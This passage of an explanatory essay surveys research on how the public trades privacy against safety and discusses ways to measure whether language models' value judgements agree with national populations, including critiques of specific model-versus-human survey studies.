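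Ratings of importance have a similar limitation, because a person who gives both privacy and safety the top rating hasn't said which should give way when they conflict. In 2022, Jakesch and colleagues asked 607 members of the US public and 140 AI practitioners to rate the importance of various values in AI systems. Both groups put privacy first, according to Yamani and colleagues. Going by the share of "extremely important" ratings, the public put safety second and performance third. Practitioners put fairness, human autonomy and performance after privacy, so safety came fifth at best.

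### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers often use conjoint experiments to find out what people would give up. Participants choose between invented options that differ in several features at once. For example, parents might choose between two school messaging services, which can differ in price, how long the school keeps messages, and whether a counsellor must approve each time someone reads them. A computer sets each feature at random, so services that require a counsellor's approval are no cheaper on average than the others. If parents choose them more often, the approval requirement must be the reason.

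The usual summary is the average marginal component effect. This is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes, averaged over all respondents and all combinations of the other features. Here is an example with invented figures, showing how often parents chose each kind of service:

| | Messages kept for a month | Messages kept for five years | Average |
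|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor must approve | 66% | 46% | 56% |
| No approval needed | 50% | 38% | 44% |

The effect of requiring approval is 56 − 44, or 12 percentage points. It is 16 points when the school keeps messages for a month and 8 when it keeps them for five years, so the average depends on how often each period appeared in the experiment. The average also doesn't measure how many parents want a counsellor, because a minority who always choose the service with a counsellor can outweigh a majority who would slightly prefer to do without one but usually decide on price.

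### What Europeans would accept online

The EU-funded project PACT used closely related methods in one of the largest studies of privacy and security, surveying 26,443 adults in 27 EU countries between August and November 2013. In *Public preferences for internet surveillance, data retention and privacy enhancing services*, Potoglou, Dunkerley and colleagues (2017) analysed the answers of 16,463 people who had imagined buying an internet connection. On each of five cards, participants chose one of two providers or neither. The providers differed in price, the records they stored, how long they kept them, who could see them, when the police could monitor customers continuously, and what help they gave with privacy.

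The researchers gave every feature a coefficient and added these up to get a provider's total appeal, which predicts choices by the same formula as the scores in the Bradley–Terry model. If two providers are identical except that one allows police surveillance with a warrant and the other never allows it, the difference in appeal is 0.153. Among people who choose one of the two, about 54 per cent should therefore choose the provider that allows it. The other results convert in the same way:

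| Feature | Compared with | Coefficient | Share choosing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance only with a warrant | Never | +0.153 | 54% |
| Without a warrant, in a declared emergency | Never | −0.321 | 42% |
| Without a warrant, at any time | Never | −1.059 | 26% |
| Provider stores websites visited | Stores nothing | −0.333 | 42% |
| Provider stores everything, including e-mail text | Stores nothing | −0.847 | 30% |
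| Police worldwide can see records | Nobody else can | −0.644 | 34% |
| Provider hides internet use from others | No help with privacy | +0.819 | 69% |

Participants cared more about whether surveillance required a warrant than about whether it happened at all. About 77 per cent would choose a provider that required a warrant over one that didn't. Daniel Solove argued that this comparison, between surveillance with and without oversight, was usually the relevant one. On average, participants did not give privacy absolute priority over safety, since they slightly preferred some surveillance to none. However, many may have expected the police to obtain warrants only for other people, in which case they were giving up someone else's privacy for their own safety.

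The coefficients also imply that storing all of a customer's internet activity lowers a provider's appeal by 0.847, while hiding that activity from others raises it by 0.819. An average participant would therefore be almost indifferent between a provider that did both and one that did neither. This may be partly because the equation adds up the effects of each feature separately. In reality, people might care less about hiding their activity from others if the provider had already stored all of it.

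The price results make it hard to put a monetary value on privacy, because people who reported their income preferred an unchanged bill to a discount of up to €3 a month. Potoglou and colleagues suggest that the discount may have seemed too small to compensate people for disclosing their data.

### What they would accept on trains

People in the same project favoured surveillance much more when they imagined travelling by train or metro. In *Public Preference for Data Privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2016), 12,957 people chose between journeys with different cameras, guards, security checks, delays and surcharges. They preferred every type of camera to none. The most popular type could recognise faces, and about 73 per cent would choose it over no cameras on an otherwise identical journey.

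They also preferred the operator to keep footage for 15 days rather than only watch it live, but keeping it for 45 days was less popular. They disliked giving police forces in other countries access. Only about 44 per cent would choose random bag checks and physical searches over no checks.

Respondents welcomed cameras on platforms but objected to a stored list of websites. Nissenbaum's theory offers an explanation, since passengers expect strangers to see them on a platform, but people reading at home don't expect anyone to keep a record of it. A shift in national values can't explain the difference, because respondents took part in up to two of the project's three experiments, so the groups overlapped and answered in the same months.

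Participants were not told in either experiment how much safety they would gain. Patil and colleagues deliberately avoided saying how effective the measures were, so people had to rely on their own beliefs. A strong preference for cameras could therefore come from giving safety a large weight, or from believing that cameras greatly reduce the risk of harm (the reduction is *p* in the staff's rule for disclosure).

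Veisten and colleagues' earlier experiment on air travel did include the number of deaths from a terrorist attack. Its 472 Norwegian participants tended to avoid a body scanner to protect their privacy, even when accepting it could have reduced the risk of terrorism. Europeans therefore do not always accept measures that promise safer travel.

### Giving up rights in a pandemic

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries, collected during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the danger was real to everyone surveyed. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. A longer survey in spring 2020 covered 13,352 people in seven countries, including China, South Korea and the United States.

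One statement read, "I am willing to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms during a crisis", and gave the health and well-being of society as the reason. Other statements were about letting the government access personal data, control the media or suspend democratic procedures. People answered from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted answers above 5 as willing.

At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice rights. The share was highest in China, at 83 per cent, and lowest in Japan, at 42 per cent. This gap may be exaggerated, because the survey counted people who chose 5 on its scale to express uncertainty as unwilling. If Japanese respondents chose the middle of the scale more often than others, their share would fall even if few of them firmly objected. People in many countries ranked rights similarly, though, and put privacy above a free press.

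The longer survey also asked how many people a policy would have to save, out of every 100 who would otherwise die of COVID-19, to win the respondent's support. Respondents who had seen no extra information about the disease wanted an average of 49 lives saved before they would let the government track the phones and contacts of people who had tested positive, and 55 before they would let it track everyone.

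Taken literally, the average answer means rejecting phone tracking of infected people even if it prevented 40 per cent of deaths. That is hard to reconcile with the large majority who said they would sacrifice their rights. Some people may have used the numbers as a general scale of approval, with 50 as a neutral answer. The question also didn't state how many people would die in total. Alsan and colleagues compared it with a version that did, and answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.76, so this omission probably isn't the main problem.

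The researchers also checked whether the answers were related to behaviour. They gave people in a separate sample a chance to direct $1,000 of the team's money to groups such as Privacy International, and to promote petitions against lockdowns and vaccine mandates. These decisions correlated strongly with the survey answers. This makes the broad differences between people more credible, but it doesn't confirm the number of lives they said they would require.

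Kokkoris and Kamleitner's study from the same year found far more reluctance. They asked people how willing they were to give up privacy for public health, whether they accepted sacrifices already made, and whether they would share data in similar situations. Acceptance of data sharing averaged only 2.86 out of 7, although participants' sense of responsibility for helping others averaged 5.82, according to Chen and colleagues.

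The two studies used different samples, scales and wording, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A person who agrees to sacrifice "rights and freedoms" in a crisis may be thinking of staying at home, and may still object to handing over medical or location data. Public support for emergency measures in general is therefore weak evidence of support for a particular loss of privacy.

### Tracking apps in Germany, the United States and China

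In *Apps Against the Spread*, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020) asked about more specific losses of privacy. Between June and August 2020, they surveyed 1,003 people in Germany, 1,003 in the United States and 1,019 in China. Each person read about ten hypothetical smartphone apps and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use each one.

The descriptions followed contextual integrity, specifying the data collected, whether it identified the user, who received it, what triggered its transmission, and how long the recipient kept it. They also gave the app's purpose, any technical problems and any wider benefits. The researchers excluded combinations that made no sense, such as a contact-tracing app that collected no data, which left 50,625 possible apps. Each person rated apps one at a time, so the experiment measured how acceptable each app was, not which of two apps people would choose.

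Chinese participants were the most willing to use the apps and Americans the least. In all three countries, contact tracing was the most popular purpose and enforcing quarantine the least popular, but the differences between purposes were small compared with the gap between China and the other two countries. Germans and Americans preferred anonymous apps, while Chinese participants preferred apps that collected personalised data. In Germany and the United States, 15 to 21 per cent of participants were unwilling to use any app.

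The danger of infection at the time can't explain this order, because people were less willing to use the apps in countries with higher infection rates. In the week of each survey, there were about 104 new cases per 100,000 people in the United States, 3 in Germany and 0.02 in China.

Experience is a more plausible explanation. Chinese cities had introduced mandatory health codes in February 2020, and people often had to show a personal code to enter a place. Chinese participants may have associated identification with being allowed to move around. Germany's national contact-tracing app came out a few days after the German survey ended, so most Germans were judging something unfamiliar. The Chinese sample also represented only adults who used the internet, and some may have been reluctant to criticise a kind of app their government required.

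Chinese participants also thought the apps would do more to fight the pandemic, and expected more people to use them. They could therefore have given privacy as much weight as Americans did and still been more willing to give some of it up. But within China, people's acceptance was unrelated to their concerns or to the benefits they expected, which counts against this explanation.

Other research summarised by Utz and colleagues shows that people's answers can depend heavily on whether a question mentions a benefit. In spring 2020, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,612 Americans, who preferred apps that stored data on users' own phones and didn't track their location. A few weeks later, Li and colleagues told a small sample of 208 Americans that sharing infected users' recent locations could reveal where the virus was spreading, and a majority preferred apps that used central servers and shared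 locations.

### Differences between countries and within them

*Public Perception of Security and Privacy* (Patil, Patruni and colleagues, 2015), a summary of the PACT surveys, describes preferences as "surprisingly consistent across the EU". Most countries' coefficients for internet providers did not differ significantly from the average, but those that did often differed by a large amount. Finns were unusually opposed to having anything stored. Lithuanians accepted the storage of any kind of record, but were even more opposed than other Europeans to police surveillance without a warrant.

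Lithuanians seemed to care little about privacy when asked about storage but a great deal when asked about warrants, so no single ranking of privacy and safety describes their answers. One explanation is that they objected less to records being kept than to police using them without supervision.

Worry about privacy also predicted people's choices poorly. Lithuania and Latvia had some of the largest shares of people who were highly concerned about online privacy, yet people in both countries were more willing than average to let a provider store records. Finns were the most opposed to storage, although Finland had one of the largest shares of people with no concerns. Ratings of concern may reflect how often people expect misuse, while choices also depend on what they think they would gain.

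In the same experiment, age, sex and education made less difference than the largest gaps between countries. Women and people who had only completed secondary school were slightly less keen on a provider that stored nothing. People aged 18 to 24 were more willing than others to let providers store the websites they visited, and those over 65 were slightly less keen on a ban on continuous police surveillance. The coefficients for these group differences ranged from about 0.11 to 0.28 in size, while those for countries reached 1.06.

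That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the researchers reported only statistically significant differences. The sample had more than 8,000 women but only 400 to 770 people in each country, so a difference between countries had to be larger than one between the sexes to reach significance. Small national differences would therefore be missing from the results, and the reported ones are probably overestimates.

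The interview method may explain some of the remaining differences between countries. In each of Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia, people were interviewed face to face and were more accepting than average of some form of storage, sharing or surveillance. People in Finland, Ireland and Luxembourg, who were more protective of privacy, answered online. People may be less willing to object to police surveillance in front of an interviewer. Potoglou and colleagues adjusted for how consistently people answered under each method, but this would not remove a tendency to give more socially acceptable answers in person.

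On trains, too, women favoured cameras more than men did, people aged 55 to 64 favoured them more than other age groups, and those aged 18 to 24 favoured them less. On average, every age group preferred having cameras to not having them.

Minority groups have often been more wary of security measures. In a study of 860 adults in the eastern United States, described by Patil and colleagues, Black, Hispanic and Asian people and members of minority religions were less willing to accept full-body scanning at airports. In London trials, scanners were a particular problem for younger and Muslim women. In an experiment with just over 2,000 people in Britain, travellers generally preferred stations with more specialised security staff, but people who were neither white nor conservative tended to avoid stations with uniformed soldiers.

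In every country that Alsan and colleagues studied during the pandemic, people with less income or education were less willing than better-off people to sacrifice rights. Black Americans were less willing than white Americans, even though COVID-19 hit their communities especially hard. The researchers connect this with the long struggle for equal rights and with the lack of other routes to political influence, such as lobbying and donations.

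Another possible reason follows from Waldron's question about whose liberty is lost. People who expect the police to search them more often than others have more to lose from the same police power, so they may reasonably oppose it even if they give privacy the same weight as their neighbours do.

### Trust and danger

Trust can affect both the benefit and the loss of privacy in the staff's rule for disclosure. Suppose two people give equal weight to privacy and safety, and set the severity of a harm at 100. One trusts the government, believes a surveillance programme would cut the risk of harm from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and puts the loss of privacy at 5. The benefit is 0.08 × 100, or 8, so she supports the programme. The other expects the risk to fall only to 6 per cent, and puts the loss at 10 because she thinks officials will reuse the data. She opposes the programme because its benefit,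 4, is smaller than the loss.

A survey would record these two people as disagreeing about privacy and safety, although they disagree only about the government. If most people in one country resemble the first and most people in another resemble the second, the countries will appear to have different values. Altmann and colleagues' survey of five Western countries in spring 2020, which Utz and colleagues also describe, found that people who trusted their national government less were less willing to install a contact-tracing app. Since the survey didn't change anyone's trust, this alone doesn't prove that lower trust made people less willing.

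Beliefs about danger work in a similar way. Alsan and colleagues assume that person *i* gives up right *j* when the risk she perceives exceeds her threshold for that right:

*R*ᵢ > *c*ᵢⱼ

Whether people give up a right depends on how much risk they perceive and on their threshold, the level of perceived risk at which they would give it up. Alsan and colleagues did not try to separate these two effects, so their figures for China and Japan can't show that people in the two countries rank health and rights differently. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each of two countries, but everyone in the first perceived a risk of 60 and everyone in the second a risk of 30, then 60 per cent would give up the right in the first country and 30 per cent in the second.

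Fear changed people's answers. One method compared regions and weeks with different death rates, and accounted for lasting differences between regions, changes over time and the strictness of local rules. When people's worry about health rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), the share willing to relax privacy protections rose by 12.9 percentage points.

The other method was an experiment in which a random half of the participants outside China learned how quickly the virus could spread and saw pictures of overwhelmed hospitals. The researchers estimated that the extra worry raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 16 points and reduced the number of lives that tracking everyone would have to save from about 55 to about 41. Across both methods, a one-standard-deviation rise in worry had an effect equal to 68 to 83 per cent of the gap between the average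 Chinese and American respondent. A few screens of information probably didn't change anyone's basic values, so countries could differ by that much without having different values.

Information about government abuses had the opposite effect. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies. A randomly selected group read about how China and South Korea had restricted civil liberties to contain COVID-19. People in this group became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried that rights would erode in the long term.

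These experiments show that danger and distrust can change people's answers, but not that they explain the differences between countries. According to Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal*, people who grow up feeling that survival is uncertain tend to put physical and economic security first. This effect could last for decades, whatever the current infection rate, and could help explain China's answers to the World Values Survey. The evidence from tracking apps suggests that current danger matters less for differences between countries than for differences within them.

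The evidence about terrorism is also mixed. Patil and colleagues found that people in Spain, France and Britain, unlike most Europeans, preferred random checks with a metal detector or body scanner to no checks. They suggest that past terrorist attacks may explain this preference, and the same preference in Italy. Bulgarians also preferred the checks, but the researchers' explanation there is that the country's small metro system had no such equipment.

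Historical explanations are even harder to test. Potoglou and colleagues suggest that a history of state surveillance may explain why people in Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia were more tolerant of some practices. Patil and colleagues use the same kind of history to explain why Greeks, unusually, opposed storing camera footage. In the working paper that preceded the published study of civil liberties, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) reported that people who had lived under communist regimes were less willing to sacrifice rights. A history of surveillance could make people used to it or afraid of it, so researchers need to say in advance which effect they expect.

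Researchers who want to compare values between countries should therefore keep as many of the facts the same as they can. In the school case, they could tell parents everywhere that a pupil has a 10 per cent risk of serious harm, that reading her messages would reduce it to 2 per cent, and that only a counsellor would see them. They would also have to ask whether the parents believed this, because a parent who thinks the school will pass the messages to the police is weighing a different trade-off.

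## Measuring agreement between a model and a population

The claim that a model "agrees with Germans" about privacy and safety could mean that it gives the answer most Germans give, that its answers split in the same proportions as theirs, that it weighs the same considerations, or that it hesitates over the same cases. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others, so researchers have to decide which to measure before they calculate a score.

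### Four kinds of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the model and the population have the same most common answer. It ignores the size of each majority, so a country that favours safety by 51 to 49 counts the same as one that favours it by 99 to 1.

A stricter measure compares response distributions, meaning the share of people, or of a model's repeated answers, that falls on each option. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result:

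TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of people who choose option *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the model's share. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. With two options, it is the gap between the human and model percentages for either option.

Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with *M*, the average of the two:

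JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*) / *M*(*x*)) + ½ Σₓ *Q*(*x*) log₂(*Q*(*x*) / *M*(*x*))

The divergence also runs from 0 to 1, but small gaps count for much less, because doubling a small gap roughly quadruples it. Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 is as far from them as one that always answers 1.

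Two choosers can have the same response distribution and still weigh things differently. A country and a model might each favour telling the parents in half of all cases, but the country might do so when the risk is high and the model when the parents seem kind. Researchers can find out by varying the facts, as in a conjoint experiment, and seeing which ones change the answers. They can also compare two rankings of values with Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

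ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of values and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of value *i*. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

Suppose people rank safety first, then privacy, honesty and autonomy, and a model swaps the first two. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. If the list had 16 values and the model swapped only the top two, the correlation would be 0.997. A high correlation over a long list is therefore very weak evidence that a model and a population would resolve a conflict between privacy and safety in the same way.

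Indecision is the hardest of the four to measure. A country's responses may be evenly split because half its people firmly support each option, or because everyone is torn. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask the same people more than once or let them say they can't decide.

### Two countries and two models

Suppose that country A favours safety over privacy by 70 to 30, and country B favours privacy by 60 to 40. One model answers "safety" 55 per cent of the time, and another always does. These are their total variation distances from each country, and from a pooled sample in which the countries have equal weight:

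| Model | Majorities matched | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from pooled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "safety" 55% of the time | 1 of 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Always answers "safety" | 1 of 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The first model matches the pooled sample exactly but misses each country by 15 points. A researcher who reported only the pooled result would call the model perfectly representative. The exact match also depends on weighting the countries equally. If A had ten times the population of B and the researcher weighted by population, the pooled share for safety would be about 67 per cent, and the model would miss it by 12 points.

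Both models match the majority in country A but not in country B, so counting majority matches can't distinguish them. Jensen–Shannon divergence separates them more sharply than total variation does. The first model's divergence is about 0.02 from each country, while the second's is about 0.17 from A and 0.40 from B.

Some researchers instead calculate how often a model agrees with each person and take the average. In country A, the model that always answers "safety" agrees with 70 per cent of people. A model whose answers exactly matched A's distribution would agree with a randomly chosen person only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This method therefore gives a higher score to a model that always gives the majority's answer than to one that reproduces the population's disagreement.

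### The same question in another language

A fair comparison gives people and models the same question and options. This is difficult when the people answered years earlier, in a different format and in many languages.

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models that are now old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They wrote 460 of these dilemmas in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the options in both orders.

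One study calculated how often each model and the human participants spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. Its misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the model's six shares and the human ones, which can range from 0 to about 2.45. A score of 0.6 would mean a gap of about 25 percentage points on every preference if the error were spread evenly. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below that. GPT-4o mini was among the furthest from people, largely because it nearly always chose the same way, such as saving humans over pets every time.

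The models' scores also varied between languages. Among the five most widely spoken languages, Llama 3.1 70B's scores ranged from 0.38 in Chinese to 0.68 in Spanish. Most models' judgements were no further from people's in languages with few speakers than in languages with many.

Several differences in method could have increased the distances. The original participants saw pictures, while the models read text. The prompt also supplied the start of each model's answer, so the model had to name a group to save. The models ran at temperature zero, which exaggerates slight leanings and may explain part of GPT-4o mini's extreme result. The Moral Machine grouped people by country, but the researchers could group the models' answers only by language, so they compared Americans and Britons with the same English answers. For countries with several languages, they took an average, weighting each language's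 scores by its number of speakers.

A prompt's language is also a clue to where the user lives, so a model might change its answer because of the language itself or because of what it infers about the user. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tried to separate these effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. For nine countries, the prompts came in the local language alone, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The baseline was a plain English version for the United States. Two model judges scored the 840 answers on four scales. The main scale ran from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

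Adding a country's name to an English prompt made all three models' advice more collectivist. The cleanest test of language compares English and local-language prompts that name the same country. Using the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points, raised Gemini's by 0.14, and raised GPT-5.4's by 0.09, though the GPT-5.4 change could easily be chance. These effects are small on a five-point scale, and with three models tested, neither Claude's nor Gemini's is clearly significant. A researcher who added the country's name and changed the language at the same time could have mistaken the effect of the name for an effect of translation.

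The study's better-known finding, that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local values, is much less secure. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice with World Values Survey averages converted to the same five-point scale. Japan's converted average is exactly 5.00 for both divorce and religion. According to the paper, 5.00 means that a country's average reached the end of the survey's scale, but that would require every Japanese respondent to have given the most extreme answer. India's figure for gender roles is 2.08 in the paper's text but 1.00 in its table of values. The conversion may have stretched the scale so that the lowest and highest countries landed near its ends. If so, subtracting a country's figure from a model's score doesn't measure how far apart they are. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between languages, which doesn't use these figures.

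### How much people differ from one another

The distance between a model and a population is hard to interpret without a human baseline. In the invented example, countries A and B are 0.30 apart, and the model that answers "safety" 55 per cent of the time is closer to each of them than that. Researchers can also split a population at random and compare the halves. If the model is at least as close to one half as the other half is, the data can't show that it differs from the population.

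Sampling error makes some measured distance between a model and a population inevitable. If two groups of 100 people come from the same evenly split population, the shares choosing "safety" will differ by about 6 percentage points on average. A model's repeated answers vary in the same way, so if it answers "safety" 55 per cent of the time and a researcher asks it 50 times, the observed share could easily be between 41 and 69 per cent. Asking thousands of times would shrink this error, but only for that wording of the question.

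These problems are most serious in *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), which compared 112 people from seven countries with five models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The people and models rated 56 values in four settings: healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services. The researchers worded each question to the models in eight ways and averaged the answers, a sensible precaution that few other studies take.

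People often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it. This difference doesn't show how people would trade privacy for safety, because participants rated each value separately and didn't have to give up anything for national security. A state's security also differs from that of its ordinary citizens, as Waldron pointed out. The participants' comments suggest that many of them were thinking about what an AI tool should value. Some called ambition and wealth irrelevant to AI, and a model might likewise consider national security irrelevant to a writing assistant.

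Shen and colleagues had only four people represent each country in each setting. If 60 per cent of a country endorses a value, the chance that at least three of four randomly chosen people endorse it is less than 50 per cent. They found that agreement was lowest in India for every model, but this result depends on 16 Indian participants.

Their main score is also easy to misread. They reduced each rating to agreement or disagreement with the value and calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, at 0.529. But they coded agreement as 0 and disagreement as 1, and the usual F1 score counts only shared 1s as matches, which here are the values that both the model and the population reject. If a model and a population both endorse 40 of the 56 values, both reject 6, and differ on 10, they match on 82 per cent, but the F1 score is only 0.55. If the researchers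 used the usual version, a model with a "moderate" score like theirs may still largely agree with a population about which values matter.

### Disagreement and indecision over kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), measured all four kinds of agreement. It compared nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with people from earlier experiments who had decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the first part, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times.

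The models usually matched the majority when only age or drinking differed, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched it less often when only the number of dependants differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tended to favour the patient with fewer. In a separate set of cases, models agreed with people when one patient was better in every respect. More than 90 per cent of people typically made the same choice in those cases. When people were divided, most models often chose the patient that the majority had rejected.

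The response distributions differed more consistently. People chose the less popular patient 17.3 per cent of the time. The models departed from their own usual choice less often, from 0.2 per cent of answers (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). The models ran at temperature 1, so a temperature of zero can't explain the difference.

To compare how people and models weighed age, drinking and health, the researchers used eight patient profiles. Each patient was young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. A total of 289 people had judged all 28 pairs, and each model did so 30 times. People generally put youth ahead of light drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always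 chose the lighter drinker. These four models behaved as if one consideration had lexical priority, while people traded the considerations off.

The format strongly affected this result. In the main experiment, the models answered the whole series in one conversation, as the human participants had in one sitting. In this format, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age. When the researchers presented each pair in a new conversation, both models gave age lexical priority instead. The single conversation is the fairer match with the human experiment, but someone who asks a chatbot about one case is using the second format.

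To measure indecision, the researchers added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a university news article about the study, reports Hosseini's suggestion that people may hesitate because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. If so, a person who flips the coin may still have a preference, and a model that chooses a patient hasn't necessarily overlooked a difficulty that people noticed.

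Dickerson and colleagues also trained four small models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0 to 76.7 per cent accuracy, although a simple decision tree reached 77.6 per cent. When the coin was available, the models used it much more than before training, but they still missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had used it.

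That failure rate may be less bad than it sounds, because the test checked whether a model could predict individuals, which is much harder than matching a population. Suppose people flip the coin at random in 20 per cent of cases, and a model independently does the same. Its rate of indecision would match theirs, but it would miss 80 per cent of the cases in which a particular person hesitated.

Critics can object that comparing one model with hundreds of people is unfair. A person asked the same question 60 times might give the same answer every time, and nobody would call her unrepresentative for having a settled opinion. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. Many users consult the same system, so its answers have an effect that one person's opinion does not. This is a good reason to measure how concentrated the answers are, but it doesn't establish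 that a model should answer at random in the same proportions as the public. A pupil whose secret is at stake gains nothing from a model that tells her parents in 70 per cent of identical cases.

### Which people a model agrees with

A national average also conceals differences between groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They then scored the model's agreement with each person on each question:

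agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They averaged this over the 45 survey items that every model answered, counting some alternative wordings of the same question as separate items. The averages ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. But a model can get a high score by choosing the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that answers 3 scores 0.76 and one that answers 1 scores 0.60, although neither reflects the spread of opinion. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest averages, tended to choose middle answers. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model represents Europeans best.

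The differences between groups are more informative, because they show how the same model answers compare with different people's answers. The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step on a five-point question. The gap was 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.04 between people who felt most and least comfortable on their income. Women's scores were only 0.01 higher than men's. Agreement also rose with education.

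Wightman and colleagues checked whether countries differed only because some have more educated or wealthier people. They reweighted each country's respondents to resemble the whole sample, and the gaps between countries hardly shrank. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation in individuals' scores, depending on the model. That was roughly as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics explained together, and the best predictions used both.

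Several of the questions were about gay rights and gender equality, and most models answered these by supporting equal rights or refused to answer. Opinions on these topics may account for much of the gap between religious and non-religious people. A Bulgarian who disagrees with a model about gay couples adopting children could still agree with it about police surveillance.

### Whether such comparisons measure anything stable

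In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that survey-based comparisons rest on three assumptions: that a model's agreement with a culture doesn't depend on how researchers ask the questions, that agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Their experiments cast doubt on all three. If they are right, a finding that a model agrees most with Swedes may reflect the choice of questions and format more than any stable trait of the model.

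The other studies partly support the objection about format. Jin and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, wording each dilemma in five ways. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 per cent of cases, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected from coin tosses, so wording affected the answers but did not fully determine them. In the kidney study, swapping the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in five of the 14 choices, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Across models, nearly all the changes occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependants.

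Researchers can therefore reply that the instability is measurable, varies between models and is concentrated in certain conflicts. They should report the range of results across wordings and orders, because averaging can produce a ranking that the model never gave in any single format. In a similar check, Wightman and colleagues resampled both the people and the models' repeated answers. The models' overall scores moved, but the differences between groups stayed much the same. This is reassuring about random variation, but all the answers came from the same English prompts, so the resampling doesn't test the effect of wording.

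The objection that results on one issue may not extend to another is harder to answer. When Wightman and colleagues looked only at the 21 questions that describe a person's values in general terms, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it had across the wider set of questions. A model close to Swedes on climate and gender may therefore not be close to them on privacy. Researchers can still draw conclusions about the issues they tested.

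All three models in the ten-country study changed their answers when steered with the name of a country, but this doesn't show that the answers moved closer to what people there believe. Studies of a model's default answers don't rely on the assumption that steering has this effect.

A questionnaire may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. One item in the European survey describes someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings and avoid danger, and asks how much the respondent is like that. A person can consider where she lives and what frightens her, but a model has no surroundings, so its answer may reflect what people usually say or what its developers trained it to endorse. Survey researchers have tested whether such items measure the same values in different European countries, with fairly good results, but they tested only people.

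*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, argues that evidence from models challenges the idea that values are stable dispositions that carry over between situations. It also reports that training models to follow human preferences narrows the range of values they express, which fits the concentrated answers in the kidney study. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by asking for judgements that don't depend on having a body, a home or a medical record. For example, they could ask "Should the school tell her parents?", which means much the same whether a person or a model answers it, rather than "Would you share your medical data?"

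### What a direct test would require

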